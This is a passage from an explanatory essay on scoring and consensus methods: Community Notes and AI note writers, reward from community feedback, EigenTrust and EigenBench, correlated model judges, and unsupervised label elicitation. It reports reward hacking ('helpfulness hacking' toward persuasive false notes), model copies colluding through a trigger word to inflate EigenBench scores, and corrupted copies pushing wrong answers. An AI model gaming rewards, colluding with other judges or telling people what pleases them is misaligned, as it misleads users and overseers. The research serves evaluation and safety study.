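Many of these notes may already be good enough. In the example above, a note with 85% approval on both sides needs about 24 ratings to reach 0.40. Laprevotte examined about 530,000 notes that had passed every main check except the helpfulness threshold. A third would pass if they kept getting ratings like those they already had. But 44% of the older notes in that group got no more ratings that counted after their first day.

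Published figures for the delay vary because they measure different things. R Street looked only at notes that got a verdict and found a median of about six hours from when a note was written to its verdict. Laprevotte gives an average of 26 hours from the original post to the note's appearance. That includes the time before anyone wrote a note, and a few very slow notes raise the average. By the time a note appears, roughly 80% of the post's engagement has usually happened.

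Laprevotte proposes showing a note if its ratings are at least as strong, on eight measures, as those of several notes that X has already shown. In a replay of 857,256 notes, this rule published 75% of the notes that X had published, typically about an hour sooner. It also published 35,945 notes that X had not. Sampled raters liked these additional notes about as much as the notes that only X's system had chosen. But the rule makes past decisions a standard for later ones, as Yin and Tan's method does with promoted claims. If X shows a bad note on weak ratings, that precedent can only make it easier for later notes to pass.

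### Turning the score into a reward

Li, De and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs*, proposed letting language models write notes while people continued to rate them. They also proposed training the models on the ratings, which they call reinforcement learning from community feedback. Several of the authors worked on Community Notes at X. The training would work as follows:

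1. Train a second model on past ratings to predict how different types of users would rate a new note.
2. Have the language model write a note, and collect the predicted ratings.
3. Calculate the note's expected helpfulness score from them.
4. Use that score as the reward, so that the language model learns to write notes that score higher.

A majority vote would reward a model for pleasing the larger side, whereas this reward requires it to please both. It still doesn't require the note to be true. Suppose a model could write any of three notes on a post about a disputed election. If each side supplies the same large number of ratings, and the baseline is again 0.3, the reward is roughly the two sides' average approval rate minus 0.3.

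| Note | First side approves | Second side approves | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| True, and contradicts the post's main claim | 90% | 30% | 0.30 |
| True, but avoids the main claim | 75% | 75% | 0.45 |
| False, with convincing sources | 80% | 80% | 0.50 |

Used as a filter, the score would only block the first note, and someone could try again, but used as a reward it would train the model to stop writing such notes. The approval rates are invented, but Li and colleagues describe both dangers. They warn that models may learn "helpfulness hacking", writing persuasive notes that aren't accurate, and that this could get worse as models become better at assembling evidence for almost any claim. They also expect a model that only maximises the score to settle on a bland, inoffensive style, and suggest rewarding novelty as well. They also worry that human writers may lose interest and that raters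 may have too many notes to judge.

### What X and others have built

X admitted the first AI note writers in September 2025. Li and Bakker ran one of them for three months, using prompts and web searches rather than training on ratings. They compared its 1,614 notes with 1,332 human-written notes on the same posts. On a scale from 0 to 1, left-leaning and neutral raters scored the AI notes about 0.10 higher, but right-leaning raters scored them only about 0.01 higher. X showed 13% of the AI notes and 18% of the human ones. Li and Bakker attribute this gap partly to the AI notes arriving later, since AI writers had to wait until enough users had flagged a post. Among raters who had judged every note on a post, the AI notes scored slightly higher.

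When raters gave less than full marks, they tagged AI notes as incorrect about as often as human ones, 24% of the time compared with 23%. This is mild evidence that the AI isn't writing large numbers of inaccurate notes, but some could still be persuasive enough to mislead raters, who don't tag errors they fail to notice. Detecting those errors would require checking a sample of notes against gold labels. The AI's clearest weakness was writing notes that weren't needed, often because it took a joke literally.

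X's own system, the Community Writer, comes closer to the 2025 proposal. It uses the standard model Grok 4.20 and CN Grok, a version that X trained further on Community Notes data to improve its research, judgment and presentation. Such training can take several forms, so this alone doesn't show that X used predicted ratings as a reward. But the system already uses predicted approval to select notes. Miller and colleagues explain that each model writes up to three drafts, and another model picks the one most likely to appeal to raters. Other programs reject drafts that seem unlikely to succeed and delete published notes that are doing badly.

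In June 2026 the Community Writer produced 52% of the notes that X showed, while using 22% of the ratings. DiResta puts its share of notes shown at 55% in September. This share comes more from the number of notes it writes than from a better success rate. Raters found about 9% of its notes helpful, counting deleted notes, which is similar to the rate for other leading AI writers and lower than for some of the most prolific people. So there is no clear sign yet that training on community data produces notes that raters like better, and the success rate doesn't measure accuracy.

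X also rewards people who run AI writers by letting them submit more notes if their hit rate is high. The hit rate is the number of helpful notes minus the number of unhelpful ones, divided by the total. A writer with a hit rate of 10% may submit 50 notes a day, and one with 20% may submit 500. This gives people who want the larger quota a good reason to write about fake celebrity photographs instead of elections. The Community Writer also gives priority to posts where a model predicts that a note will succeed. Fewer writers may therefore attempt true notes on divisive subjects, and the notes they do write may still fail.

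The fears about participation have not come true so far. People wrote between 54,000 and 70,000 notes a month throughout R Street's study, with no sign that AI was displacing them. But human and AI writers aren't fully independent. Li and Bakker found that 2.6% of human notes cited posts by Grok. If Grok also writes a note on the same post, the two notes may agree because they contain the same mistake.

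Since February 2026, X has also had Grok draft "Collaborative Notes" and rewrite them in response to raters' suggestions. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (De, Slaughter and colleagues, 2026) found that the final versions scored higher than the first drafts, but only 1.8% of collaborative notes reached helpful status, compared with 14.1% of other AI notes and 9.0% of human ones. The typical collaborative note had five raters, too few to overcome the penalty. Nearly half of the suggestions contained nothing checkable, so a revision could please raters without becoming more accurate.

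*AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (2026) uses the name "reinforcement learning from community feedback" for training a model to predict which of two papers the scientific community received better, as measured by citations. Unlike Community Notes, this method doesn't require agreement between people who usually disagree, since a paper can collect hundreds of citations from a single school of thought.

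### The surprisingly popular answer

In Community Notes, a minority can block a note but can't get its own view adopted. A method that Prelec, Seung and McCoy published in Nature in 2017 can select an informed minority's answer. It asks each person for an answer and a prediction of how others will answer, then chooses the answer that is more common than people predicted, even if most people rejected it.

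*Surprisingly Popular Voting Recovers Rankings, Surprisingly!* (2021) explains it with the question of whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Many people say yes because Philadelphia is a large, famous city. The capital is Harrisburg, and people who know this often also know that others get it wrong. Suppose the votes and predictions are:

| | Share of voters | Predicted share of "yes" |
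|---|---|---|
| People who answer yes | 65% | 80% |
| People who answer no | 35% | 71% |
| Everyone | 100% | 77% |

"Yes" gets 65% of the votes, less than the 77% that people predicted. "No" gets 35%, more than the predicted 23%, so the method picks "no", which is correct.

This works if people have a realistic idea of how others would vote in each case. Suppose 90% would vote yes if Philadelphia were the capital, and 65% if it weren't. Nobody is certain which is true, so everyone predicts a yes vote between 65% and 90%. The actual vote is at one end of that range. If Philadelphia isn't the capital, 65% vote yes, which is less than anyone predicted.

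The method doesn't need a record of past votes or a division into sides, but it needs some people to have better information than others. If everyone has seen the same false report, their predictions can't reveal the error. The method can also favour a fringe belief. If 90% of people accept a true statement but the average prediction is that 92% will, the false answer is surprisingly popular, with 10% support against a predicted 8%.

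It would also be risky to use as a reward. *Wisdom of the Crowd Voting* (2021) notes that the original method assumes people don't answer strategically. In the Philadelphia example, the people who answered "yes" could all predict that nobody else would answer "yes". The average prediction for "yes" would then drop from 77% to 25%, and "yes" would win with 65% of the votes, even though it is wrong.

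## EigenBench: models scoring one another

Community Notes gives all raters equal influence after accounting for their viewpoints. EigenTrust, a method from 2003, gives more influence to raters whom others rate highly. EigenBench, which researchers at Cornell University introduced in 2025, uses EigenTrust to evaluate language models by combining their judgments of one another's answers.

### How EigenTrust works

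Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina, in *The EigenTrust Algorithm for Reputation Management in P2P Networks*, wanted to keep fake files out of file-sharing networks. (Garcia-Molina later co-wrote the TrustRank paper.) Each participant rates the others by the number of good files it got from them minus the number of bad ones. The calculation then works as follows:

1. Set negative ratings to zero, and scale each participant's ratings so that they add up to 1. Otherwise a malicious participant could give its friends enormous ratings.
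2. Start everyone with the same score.
3. Replace each participant's score with the sum of the ratings it receives, each multiplied by the rater's own score.
4. Repeat the third step until the scores stop changing.

Mathematicians call this fixed point the leading eigenvector of the table of ratings, which gives the method its name. To break up groups that praise only each other, Kamvar and colleagues also reserve a share of the trust in each round for anchors, a few "pre-trusted" participants such as the network's designers.

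Suppose A and B distribute fake files and praise each other, while C is honest. A gives three quarters of its trust to B and a quarter to C. B gives all its trust to A. C has received only fakes, so it trusts neither A nor B. The method passes the trust held by a participant like C to the anchors. If there are no anchors, we divide it equally among all three participants. In the table, an anchor receives 20% of all trust in each round.

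| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| No anchors | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.17 |
| C is the anchor | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| A is the anchor | 0.56 | 0.33 | 0.11 |

Without anchors, A scores 8/18, which is all of B's 7/18 plus a third of C's 3/18. The two cheats, A and B, score highest because most of the trust circulates between them. If C is the anchor, a fifth of their trust goes to C in every round and none comes back. If A is the anchor, the same formula increases A's lead, so Kamvar and colleagues warn against choosing an anchor who belongs to a malicious group.

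In Kamvar and colleagues' simulations, 63 honest participants, including three anchors, faced malicious ones that made up as much as 70% of the network. Only about 10% of downloads were fake, and honest participants' own mistakes would have caused about half of that. But one group can earn trust by supplying real files, then pass that trust to a second group that supplies fakes. Kamvar and colleagues tested this strategy, and Donato, Paniccia and colleagues report that EigenTrust performs poorly against an attack that combines two kinds of malicious participant.

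Another simulation had 20 participants, all honest. When everyone always downloaded from the highest-scoring participant available, one participant, different in each run, ended up supplying almost every file it could. A small early lead brought more downloads, which brought more good ratings. When participants instead chose at random in proportion to the scores, the same participant supplied only 8% of the files.

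### Eigenmorality and the bad majority

In *Eigenmorality* (2014), Scott Aaronson applied the same mathematics to ethics, without knowing about EigenTrust at the time. He defined moral people as those who cooperate with other moral people and refuse to cooperate with immoral ones. An eigenvector gives everyone a definite score, even though this definition sounds circular. His student Tyler Singer-Clark tried it on programs playing a repeated game in which each could cooperate or cheat, and the program that always cheated scored lowest.

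Aaronson also described the main objection. Suppose 98% of people are kind to each other and cruel to the other 2%, perhaps because of their skin colour. The 2% are kind to each other and return the cruelty. The calculation rates the 98% as almost perfectly good and the 2% as almost perfectly evil. The computer scientist Luca Trevisan pointed out that the calculation can't distinguish a crime syndicate hated for its crimes from an ethnic minority hated for being different. Aaronson suggested recording who started each conflict, which the ratings alone don't show.

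EigenTrust has the same problem in a milder form. Suppose one group has 98 people and the other has two, and everyone rates each member of their own group ten times as highly as each outsider. Each person in the small group then gives 83% of their trust to the large group, because it has so many more members, while each person in the large group gives only 0.2% to the small one. Each member of the large group ends up with 8.3 times the score of each member of the small one, regardless of which group deserves more trust.

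A reader of Aaronson's blog raised a different problem. People link to web pages for many reasons besides raising the pages' rank, so links contain real information. If people rated each other only to produce a score, they could choose the ratings that led to the outcome they wanted.

### How EigenBench works

Chang, Piff and colleagues (2025), in *EigenBench*, credit Aaronson's post as their inspiration. They wanted to measure qualities such as kindness, on which reasonable judges disagree and no gold label exists. The user supplies a "constitution", a written list of values, and a set of questions, mostly from the Reddit forum AskReddit. The method then works as follows:

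1. Two models answer a question without knowing that another model will judge them.
2. A third model reads the constitution, comments on each answer, and picks the better one or declares a tie. It doesn't know which models wrote the answers.
3. The judge sees the answers in both orders. If its choice changes with the order, the result counts as a tie.
4. A statistical model estimates how strongly each judge favours each model's answers, and converts this into shares of trust that add up to 1.
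5. EigenTrust combines the shares, without anchors.

Giving more weight to highly rated models' judgments assumes that a model with more of a quality is also a better judge of it. Chang and colleagues think this is likely for kindness but less likely for a quality such as plain speaking.

EigenBench tested eight models from eight developers, using about 30,000 comparisons for each constitution. An average model scores about 1500. It also asked the models to rate themselves from 1 to 7.

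| Model | Kindness | Conservatism | Deep ecology | Own rating for kindness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1551 | 1505 | 1530 | 7.00 |
| Qwen 3 | 1538 | 1452 | 1526 | 7.00 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 1530 | 1520 | 1482 | 6.13 |
| Kimi K2 | 1493 | 1439 | 1603 | 6.88 |
| GPT 4.1 | 1489 | 1505 | 1450 | 6.50 |
| Grok 4 | 1484 | 1529 | 1426 | 7.00 |
| DeepSeek v3 | 1447 | 1516 | 1435 | 6.25 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 1435 | 1514 | 1472 | 6.50 |

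The models' ratings of themselves were poor predictors of their rankings. Grok gave itself full marks for kindness but ranked sixth, while Claude gave itself the lowest mark and ranked third.

Converting the kindness scores back into trust gives Gemini 17% of the total and Llama 9%, compared with 12.5% each if all eight models were equal. The most trusted judge has only about twice the influence of the least trusted, so the ranking is probably close to what a plain average would give.

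The scores respond to deliberate changes. A small Llama model scored 1426 on a "loving" constitution. Training it on that constitution raised its score to 1573, and including the constitution in its instructions instead raised it to 1579.

### Checks against people and known answers

Seven people, including some of the researchers, made about 3,000 kindness comparisons of their own. Chang and colleagues converted each judge's preferences into shares of trust and measured the distance between pairs of judges. The average distance was 0.3133 between two people and 0.3130 between a person and a model, so they concluded that models approximate human judgments about as well as people approximate each other's.

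The figure for people includes each person's distance from themselves, which is zero. Without those zeros it is 0.37, which makes the models look even better. But the seven people's preferences varied widely, and a judge with no preferences might be closer to each of them than they were to one another. The comparison is therefore weak evidence that the models understand kindness as people do.

A test with known answers is more convincing. Fifteen models answered GPQA, a set of 448 difficult multiple-choice science questions, and judged which of two models' answers was right. EigenBench put 93 of the 105 pairs of models in the right order by accuracy without using the answer key. It ranked the seven weakest models almost perfectly but did worse near the top, placing the third most accurate model eighth and the fourth most accurate first.

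The trust scores don't show how accurate the models are. Grok 3 Mini answered 84% of the questions correctly and GPT 3.5 Turbo 31%, but their trust scores were 0.074 and 0.048. Success on science questions also doesn't show that the method works for measuring kindness. Good judges can independently reach the right answer to a science question, but models may agree about kindness because their developers trained them to write in a similar style.

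Chang and colleagues also tested whether copies of a model could conspire to raise their scores. They told up to five copies to include the word "plebeian" in their answers and to prefer any answer that contained it. The copies' scores rose rapidly as more of them joined three ordinary competitors. The copies didn't always follow the instruction, and the researchers expect that they would dominate the ranking if the instruction were more forceful and they were a majority. A developer could try something similar, since its model would be both a judge and a competitor.

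One possible protection is to use people as anchors. In a variant with six models, the preferences of one or two people determine part of the trust in each round. The two people disagreed, and the scores without anchors generally fell between theirs, so the choice of person affects the result.

### Judges that make the same mistakes

Combining several judges helps most when their errors are independent. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The reference answer for each of the 1,000 questions was the majority answer of 100 people. The nine judges were equivalent to only 2.2 independent ones by the formula Hossain and colleagues used.

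The panel's majority was right 72.0% of the time, and its best member was right 71.8% of the time. If the judges had been equally accurate individually but made independent errors, the majority would have been right about 94% of the time. All nine judges were wrong on 51 questions, while independent errors would have produced fewer than one such question. Unanimous verdicts were right 90.9% of the time, so unanimity is useful evidence but not proof. Some answers counted as errors may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences, since the gold labels were themselves decided by vote.

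More sophisticated ways of combining the votes, including weighting judges by accuracy, recovered at most 11% of the loss, even with access to the gold labels. EigenTrust has to estimate the weights without those labels, so there is little reason to expect it to do better.

Models also tend to favour others that resemble them. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* found that when two models both got a question wrong on one set of four-option questions, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. The paper then used individual models as judges, marking an answer correct if it matched the judge's own. Because this method accepts mistakes the judge shares and rejects right answers the judge missed, it overestimated the accuracy of weaker models, especially those from the judge's own company, and underestimated that of stronger ones.

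EigenBench offers a small test of this favouritism. When Claude 3.5 Haiku joined a group that already included Claude 4 Sonnet, Sonnet's kindness score rose from 1530 to 1543. But Haiku scored 1420 with Sonnet in the group and 1427 without it, so the results don't show a consistent benefit from having a model of the same family in the group.

Choosing judges from different companies may do little to stop them from accepting the same false claims. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) studied 15 open models, training simple classifiers to detect from each model's internal activity whether it treated a claim as true. With one type of classifier, pairing models from different families reduced the correlation between errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type,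 that share rose slightly.

The benefit is small because shared mistakes also depend on how often each judge is wrong:

shared false acceptances = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares of false claims that each judge accepts, and ρ is the correlation between their errors. Using more accurate judges can reduce shared errors more than using judges with less correlated errors. If each judge accepts 20% of false claims and ρ is 0.36, both accept the same false claim 9.8% of the time. Lowering ρ to 0.26 reduces this to 8.2%, while lowering each judge's share to 15% with ρ still at 0.36 reduces it to 6.8%.

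### When a model agrees with itself

People also ask one model the same question many times and treat agreement among its answers as a sign of confidence. *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) investigates why wrong answers agree so strongly. It examines 5,300 batches of 50 answers from three GPT-4.1 models. The most common answer was wrong in 3,200 batches.

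The researchers used a model's other batches on the same question to estimate how often it gave each answer, then simulated 50 independent draws with those frequencies. The simulation reproduced 81–93% of the agreement on GPQA and 59–78% on AIME, a set of competition math problems without answer options. The rest of the agreement on AIME may reflect differences between batches, because the data came from 53 people who each wrote their own prompts. With five open models and a single prompt, the simulation reproduced essentially all of the agreement.

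The model's tendency to give one particular wrong answer to each question is therefore enough to explain most of this agreement. Asking again usually produces the same wrong answer, so voting over more answers doesn't help. The study doesn't establish where this tendency comes from, though shared training data could lead different models to the same wrong answers. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026), four models from two companies all got the same six of 46 science questions wrong. When GPT-4.1 and Claude chose the same wrong option, both tended to have high confidence in it, although the sample was too small to rule out chance.

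### The consensus trap

Voting can fail when only a few judges know the right answer. *The Consensus Trap* (2026) describes experiments in which five copies of a model answered a question, and some of them received a private message confidently recommending a particular wrong answer. A vote on the finished answers worked until these corrupted copies became the majority.

The paper proposes that the copies write an answer together, taking turns to add up to 100 tokens (words or parts of words) to the same unfinished text. An honest copy can then correct a mistake before the others build on it. The group writes five answers in this way and takes a vote among them. The effect was largest for Llama 3.3 70B on puzzles about keeping track of objects that people swap:

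| Corrupted copies out of five | Correct, voting on separate answers | Correct, writing together |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98.4% | 99.2% |
| 2 | 93.0% | 94.5% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 89.1% |
| 4 | 0.0% | 65.6% |

Across five models and six sets of questions, writing together raised accuracy by an average of 25.1 percentage points when most copies were corrupted. When only a minority were corrupted, it made almost no difference on average, though it sometimes lowered accuracy. With two corrupted copies, one model's accuracy on algebra problems fell from 81% to 64%. Letting the copies read one another's finished answers and then revise their own raised accuracy by an average of only 4.0 points when most were corrupted.

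No better voting rule could have done the same. Suppose three copies answer X and two answer Y. X is right if the two copies answering Y are corrupted, and Y is right if the three answering X are. A rule that uses only the answers, and treats all copies and all answers alike, gives the same result in both cases, so if it favours X when X is right, it also favours X when Y is right. The paper proves this for any number of copies.

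Reasoning contains more information than a vote, because the other copies can check an equation or a step in an argument. In a test on 32 questions, two honest turns moved the text further towards the right answer than three corrupted turns moved it away. But the corrupted copies were only told which answer to favour. Copies told to write convincing false arguments might do more damage, and if all five had learned the same mistake in training, there would be no honest minority to correct it.

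### What agreement can certify

Gorbett and colleagues worked out exactly what one can prove from two judges' verdicts when no gold label exists. They group claims into pairs in which exactly one must be true, such as "Hall qualified before 1930" and "Hall qualified in 1930 or later". If two models accept both claims, each has accepted a falsehood, whatever Hall's real date. Counting these contradictions gives a minimum for the number of errors the models share.

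Counting contradictions gives no useful maximum for the share of accepted claims that are false, because two models that both accept only the later date don't contradict each other, even if that date is wrong. On three of the test datasets, between 8% and 37% of what a typical pair of models both accepted was false, but contradictions could prove only 2–11% false. A model that never contradicts itself would pass this check no matter how many falsehoods it accepted.

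An agreement score can therefore rank models usefully if most of the judges are better than chance and their mistakes are fairly scattered, as on GPQA. It can't show that the top model is accurate, that a particular unanimous answer is right, or that the judges meet those conditions. For questions with right answers, checking a random sample against gold labels can measure a model's accuracy even if the judges' errors are strongly correlated. Kindness has no answer key, so an EigenBench score shows only how much a particular group of models favours one another's answers under a given constitution.

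## Internal Coherence Maximization: training on labels that fit together

A developer with no answer key can still check whether a model's answers fit together. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025) introduced a training method based on this idea, Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM). A language model labels a set of examples, a search program adjusts the labels until each one is easy to predict from the others, and the model then trains on them. The method has no anchors, and every label comes from the same model.

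ICM starts with a pretrained model, which has learned from a large body of text but not yet from people's demonstrations or ratings. Such a model may have learned what a correct solution looks like and still do badly when simply asked to judge one. The researchers want to bring out this ability without human labels, because people will make more labeling mistakes as tasks get harder.

### What the score rewards

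The program looks for the labels with the highest score:

score = α × mutual predictability − number of contradictions

To measure mutual predictability, the program hides one label, shows the model all the other examples with their labels, and records the probability the model gives to the hidden label. It does this for every example and adds up the logarithms of the probabilities. Simple rules define what counts as a contradiction. For instance, two solutions to a maths problem can't both be right if their final answers differ.

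Without the second term, worthless labels can score higher than correct ones. Suppose four claims form two contradictory pairs, and the model predicts each correct label with a probability of 0.8. Mutual predictability is then 4 × ln 0.8, or −0.89. If the program labels all four claims "true", the model is given only "true" labels and predicts each one with a probability of, say, 0.99. The score then improves to 4 × ln 0.99, or −0.04.

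The penalty for the two contradictions would be 4, because the formula counts each pair in both orders. With α at 50, the researchers' usual setting, that penalty is too small to matter, because the useless labels score about −6 and the correct ones −45. Wen and colleagues found that the penalty alone left many contradictions, so their program also repairs them during the search. When they removed the consistency rules on one dataset, the search almost always gave every example the same label.

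Mutual predictability can also fail to distinguish likely labels from unlikely ones. Suppose two claims must be both true or both false, and the model assigns a 90% probability to both being true. Either label makes the other certain, so "both true" and "both false" get the same perfect score of 0. The isolated pair in Yin and Tan's method raises the same problem. In *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026) instead define coherence as the probability of all the labels together, which is 0.9 for "both true" and 0.1 for "both false". They connect this choice to an old worry among philosophers that it is circular for claims to support each other.

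### The search

Trying every combination of labels would take far too long, so the program builds up the set gradually:

1. Give eight random examples random labels, and repair any contradictions.
2. Pick another example and give it the label that the model finds most likely in light of the others.
3. If the new label contradicts an old one, try the consistent combinations for that pair and switch to the best if it improves the score.
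4. Keep the change if the total score has risen. If the score has fallen, keep the change with probability e^(change in score/temperature).
5. Lower the temperature and repeat from step 2, sometimes returning to examples that already have labels.

Accepting some bad changes early on helps the search correct its first mistakes. At the starting temperature of 10, a change that lowers the score by 5 has a 61% chance of being accepted. That chance falls to about 1% after 2,560 steps.

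Accuracy on one test fell only moderately even when all eight starting labels were wrong. This is reassuring, because a set of comparisons with every label reversed still satisfies all the rules. What the model has learned about words such as "true" and "helpful" presumably helps prevent this reversal.

### Results against gold and human labels

Wen and colleagues tested ICM on three tasks. In TruthfulQA, the model judges answers to questions that invite common misconceptions. In GSM8K, it judges solutions to school maths problems. In Alpaca, it decides which of two chatbot responses is more helpful and harmless. The researchers trained Llama models on 2,000 to 2,600 examples per task and measured accuracy on separate examples.

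| Source of the training labels | TruthfulQA | GSM8K | Alpaca |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (the pretrained model) | 60% | 48% | 50% |
| Gold labels | 92.0% | 78.1% | – |
| Human annotators | – | – | 65.5% |
| GPT-4o | 81.9% | 75.1% | 65.2% |
| ICM | 90.9% | 77.0% | 68.0% |

On the first two tasks, ICM came within about a point of gold labels. Its lead over human labels on Alpaca was about 23 of the 933 test comparisons. Each human training label came from one person, while the test labels came from a vote of four, so the human labels ICM was compared with were fairly noisy.

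The TruthfulQA result isn't fully unsupervised. *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques* (Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues, 2026) pointed out that its consistency rule used the gold labels, because it required answers to a question to have the same label whenever their gold labels matched. For example, one question asks for the biggest European city that isn't a national capital, and the answers London, Rome, Moscow and Saint Petersburg all share a gold label. If the model knows that Rome is a capital, it can label that answer false, and the rule then gives the other three the same label. This leak probably explains only part of the result, since Wen and colleagues found that accuracy on this task fell only moderately without the consistency rules.

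A fourth task asked which of two blog posts a man had written. Five human annotators were right about 60% of the time, while ICM reached 80%, the same as training on gold labels. The method is meant for tasks like this, which the model can do but people can't reliably check.

### From labels to a reward

The researchers also used ICM to train a reward model, which scores a chatbot's answers during training. They took nearly 400,000 comparisons from the data behind Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model, and discarded the human labels. They used ICM to label 6,000 of the comparisons, trained a first reward model on those, used it to label the rest, and trained the final reward model on the full set. As with promoted claims in Yin and Tan's method, labels that nobody had checked were used to produce many more.

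The final reward model scored 75.0% on RewardBench, a standard test, compared with 72.2% for one trained on the company's own human labels. The researchers then trained an assistant with each reward model, and the one trained without human labels won 60% of the comparisons between the two.

A third reward model, the one used to train Claude 3.5 Sonnet, judged those comparisons. If all three reward models overrate long or confident answers, this test wouldn't detect it. The training was also short. The released version of Claude 3.5 Haiku, which trained for much longer, won 92% of its comparisons with the human-supervised assistant. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about how an ICM-based reward would hold up in a full commercial run.

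A later version of the paper compares reward models based on Claude 4 Sonnet, a stronger model. The one trained on 5,000 pairs labelled by ICM did better than one trained on 512 human labels but, on average, worse than one trained on 5,000 human labels. On two difficult parts of RewardBench, most of the reward models scored close to chance, while the one trained on 5,000 human labels reached 66%, so those labels supplied information that ICM's search could not find in the model.

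### Poems about the sun

Wen and colleagues designed one task that ICM was bound to fail. They imagined someone who likes poems about the sun and generated pairs of poems in which only one contains the word "sun". That poem was always the right answer, but the instructions asked only which poem was better, and ICM did no better than chance.

The search can recover only a concept that is already prominent in the model when it reads the task. The model surely has a concept of the sun, but nothing connects that concept to its idea of a good poem. The search might instead settle on labels that follow rhyme or vivid imagery. Those labels could be consistent and easy to predict, so a high coherence score would not reveal that the search had found the wrong concept.

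Telling the model to prefer poems about the sun would solve this particular problem. In their announcement post, also titled *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, Wen and colleagues say that people still need to supply a task description or a set of principles, because the algorithm gives them limited control over the result. They add that people must check whether the model has understood those principles as intended.

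### Simpler methods do nearly as well

Shrivastava and colleagues tested which parts of ICM matter. Showing a pretrained model a few examples with random labels closed 53–93% of the performance gap between showing it no examples and showing it many gold-labelled ones. Much of the improvement therefore comes from making the task and its format clear.

They then fed the model's predictions back to it as examples for the next round, making the predictions consistent each time. This is a practical version of Roxanne's bootstrapping. It closed 83–100% of the gap without directly measuring mutual predictability, although labels chosen in light of other labels tend to become predictable anyway.

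They could not reproduce ICM's own results on the two datasets they tried, even with the original code and settings. On Alpaca, label accuracy reached about 75%, then fell to 46% before the program had finished a batch of 256. Knowing when to stop would have required gold labels, which users of an unsupervised method don't have.

When the training sets grew from about 2,000 examples to 30,000, accuracy with gold labels rose by about ten points. Accuracy with the simple unsupervised methods mostly stayed the same, and in some runs it fell to between 50% and 55%. Shrivastava and colleagues suggest that a model learns new things from large sets of gold labels, whereas unsupervised methods only bring out what it has already learned. They did not test ICM at this size.

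### When another feature stands out more than truth

The standard tests are also unusually easy. About half of the examples are true, every example has a right answer, and no feature is more obvious to the model than correctness. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues built datasets without these advantages for *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026). They tested bootstrapping, as a substitute for ICM that takes less compute, and classifiers that read a model's internal activity.

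In one experiment, each maths problem came with a right and a wrong solution, and the prompt said that a character agreed with one of them, chosen at random. This lowered the accuracy of most methods by more than ten percentage points. Extra punctuation on one solution usually lowered accuracy by less than five points, and a change of tense by less than two. Accuracy fell more when the distraction was more noticeable to the model.

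The ICM score offers little protection here. Suppose the program marks as true whichever solution the character likes. It then never accepts both solutions to a problem, and every label is easy to predict once the pattern is clear. These labels would be right only half the time, and a reward model trained on them would teach an assistant to agree with people.

The other datasets caused similar problems. Nearly all the methods sorted politicians' statements by political leaning when they were supposed to sort them by factual correctness. Most methods became poor at recognising malicious computer commands when 99% or more of the training examples were harmless. When the researchers mixed maths solutions with political opinions, the methods were about as confident in their labels for the opinions as in their labels for the maths.

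Canavan and colleagues didn't run ICM, so it might do somewhat better. But bootstrapping, like ICM, depends on a model's tendency to continue whatever pattern it picks up first.

### Adding four fixed answers

*Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment* (Mahbub, Pei and Feng, 2026) applied ICM to opinions. The model labels survey answers as it thinks people in a given country would. A chatbot then uses those labels as examples to predict that country's most common answers to other questions. Across 13 countries, the chatbot was right 71.7% of the time with ICM's labels and 71.2% with the real survey answers.

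The researchers also scrambled ICM's labels so that they were just as accurate but fitted together less well. The chatbot then scored about eight points lower, no better than with no examples. Wen and colleagues had found a similar effect. Mistakes obscure the pattern that a model is meant to learn when they are random, but not when they fit a pattern. But a coherent set of wrong labels would presumably be easy to learn too.

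ICM did worst on Nigeria, Indonesia and Britain. For each country, Mahbub and colleagues looked up the real survey answers to four questions, fixed them as anchor labels, and ran the search again. The table shows prediction accuracy for three ways of choosing the four questions.

| Country | Questions where ICM was least certain | Standard active learning | Random questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | 76% | 72% | 61% |
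| Indonesia | 61% | 54% | 54% |
| Nigeria | 70% | 37% | 42% |

For Nigeria, four well-chosen answers raised accuracy by more than 30 points. All the runs used the same random seed, and the search can end differently each time, so part of the difference between the columns may be luck.

Coherence fell in all three countries as accuracy rose. Fixing some labels leaves the search fewer combinations to choose from, so the best possible coherence score can only stay the same or drop. In its first run, the search had found labels that were more coherent but less accurate.

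### Does greater coherence mean greater probability?

Philosophers had already shown that there is no general rule by which more coherent claims are more likely to be true. Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann published their theory of coherence in 2003. *An Impossibility Result for Coherence Rankings* (Bovens and Hartmann, 2006) sets out the central result, considering several sources that each report one claim, under conditions that should favour coherence.

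- The sources are independent. Each report depends only on whether its own claim is true.
- The sources are equally reliable.
- Each source is more likely to report its claim if it is true than if it is false, but can be wrong.

Let x be the chance that a source reports a false claim divided by the chance that it reports a true one. For three reports, the probability that all the claims are true is:

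a₀/(a₀ + a₁x + a₂x² + a₃x³)

Here a₀ is the probability, before anyone reports, that none of the three claims is false, a₁ that exactly one is false, and so on. Bovens and Hartmann compare two sets of claims:

| | First set | Second set |
|---|---|---|
| None false | 5% | 5% |
| One false | 30% | 20% |
| Two false | 10% | 70% |
| All false | 55% | 5% |
| All true, given reports from weak sources (x = 0.5) | 17% | 15% |
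| All true, given reports from good sources (x = 0.1) | 61% | 65% |

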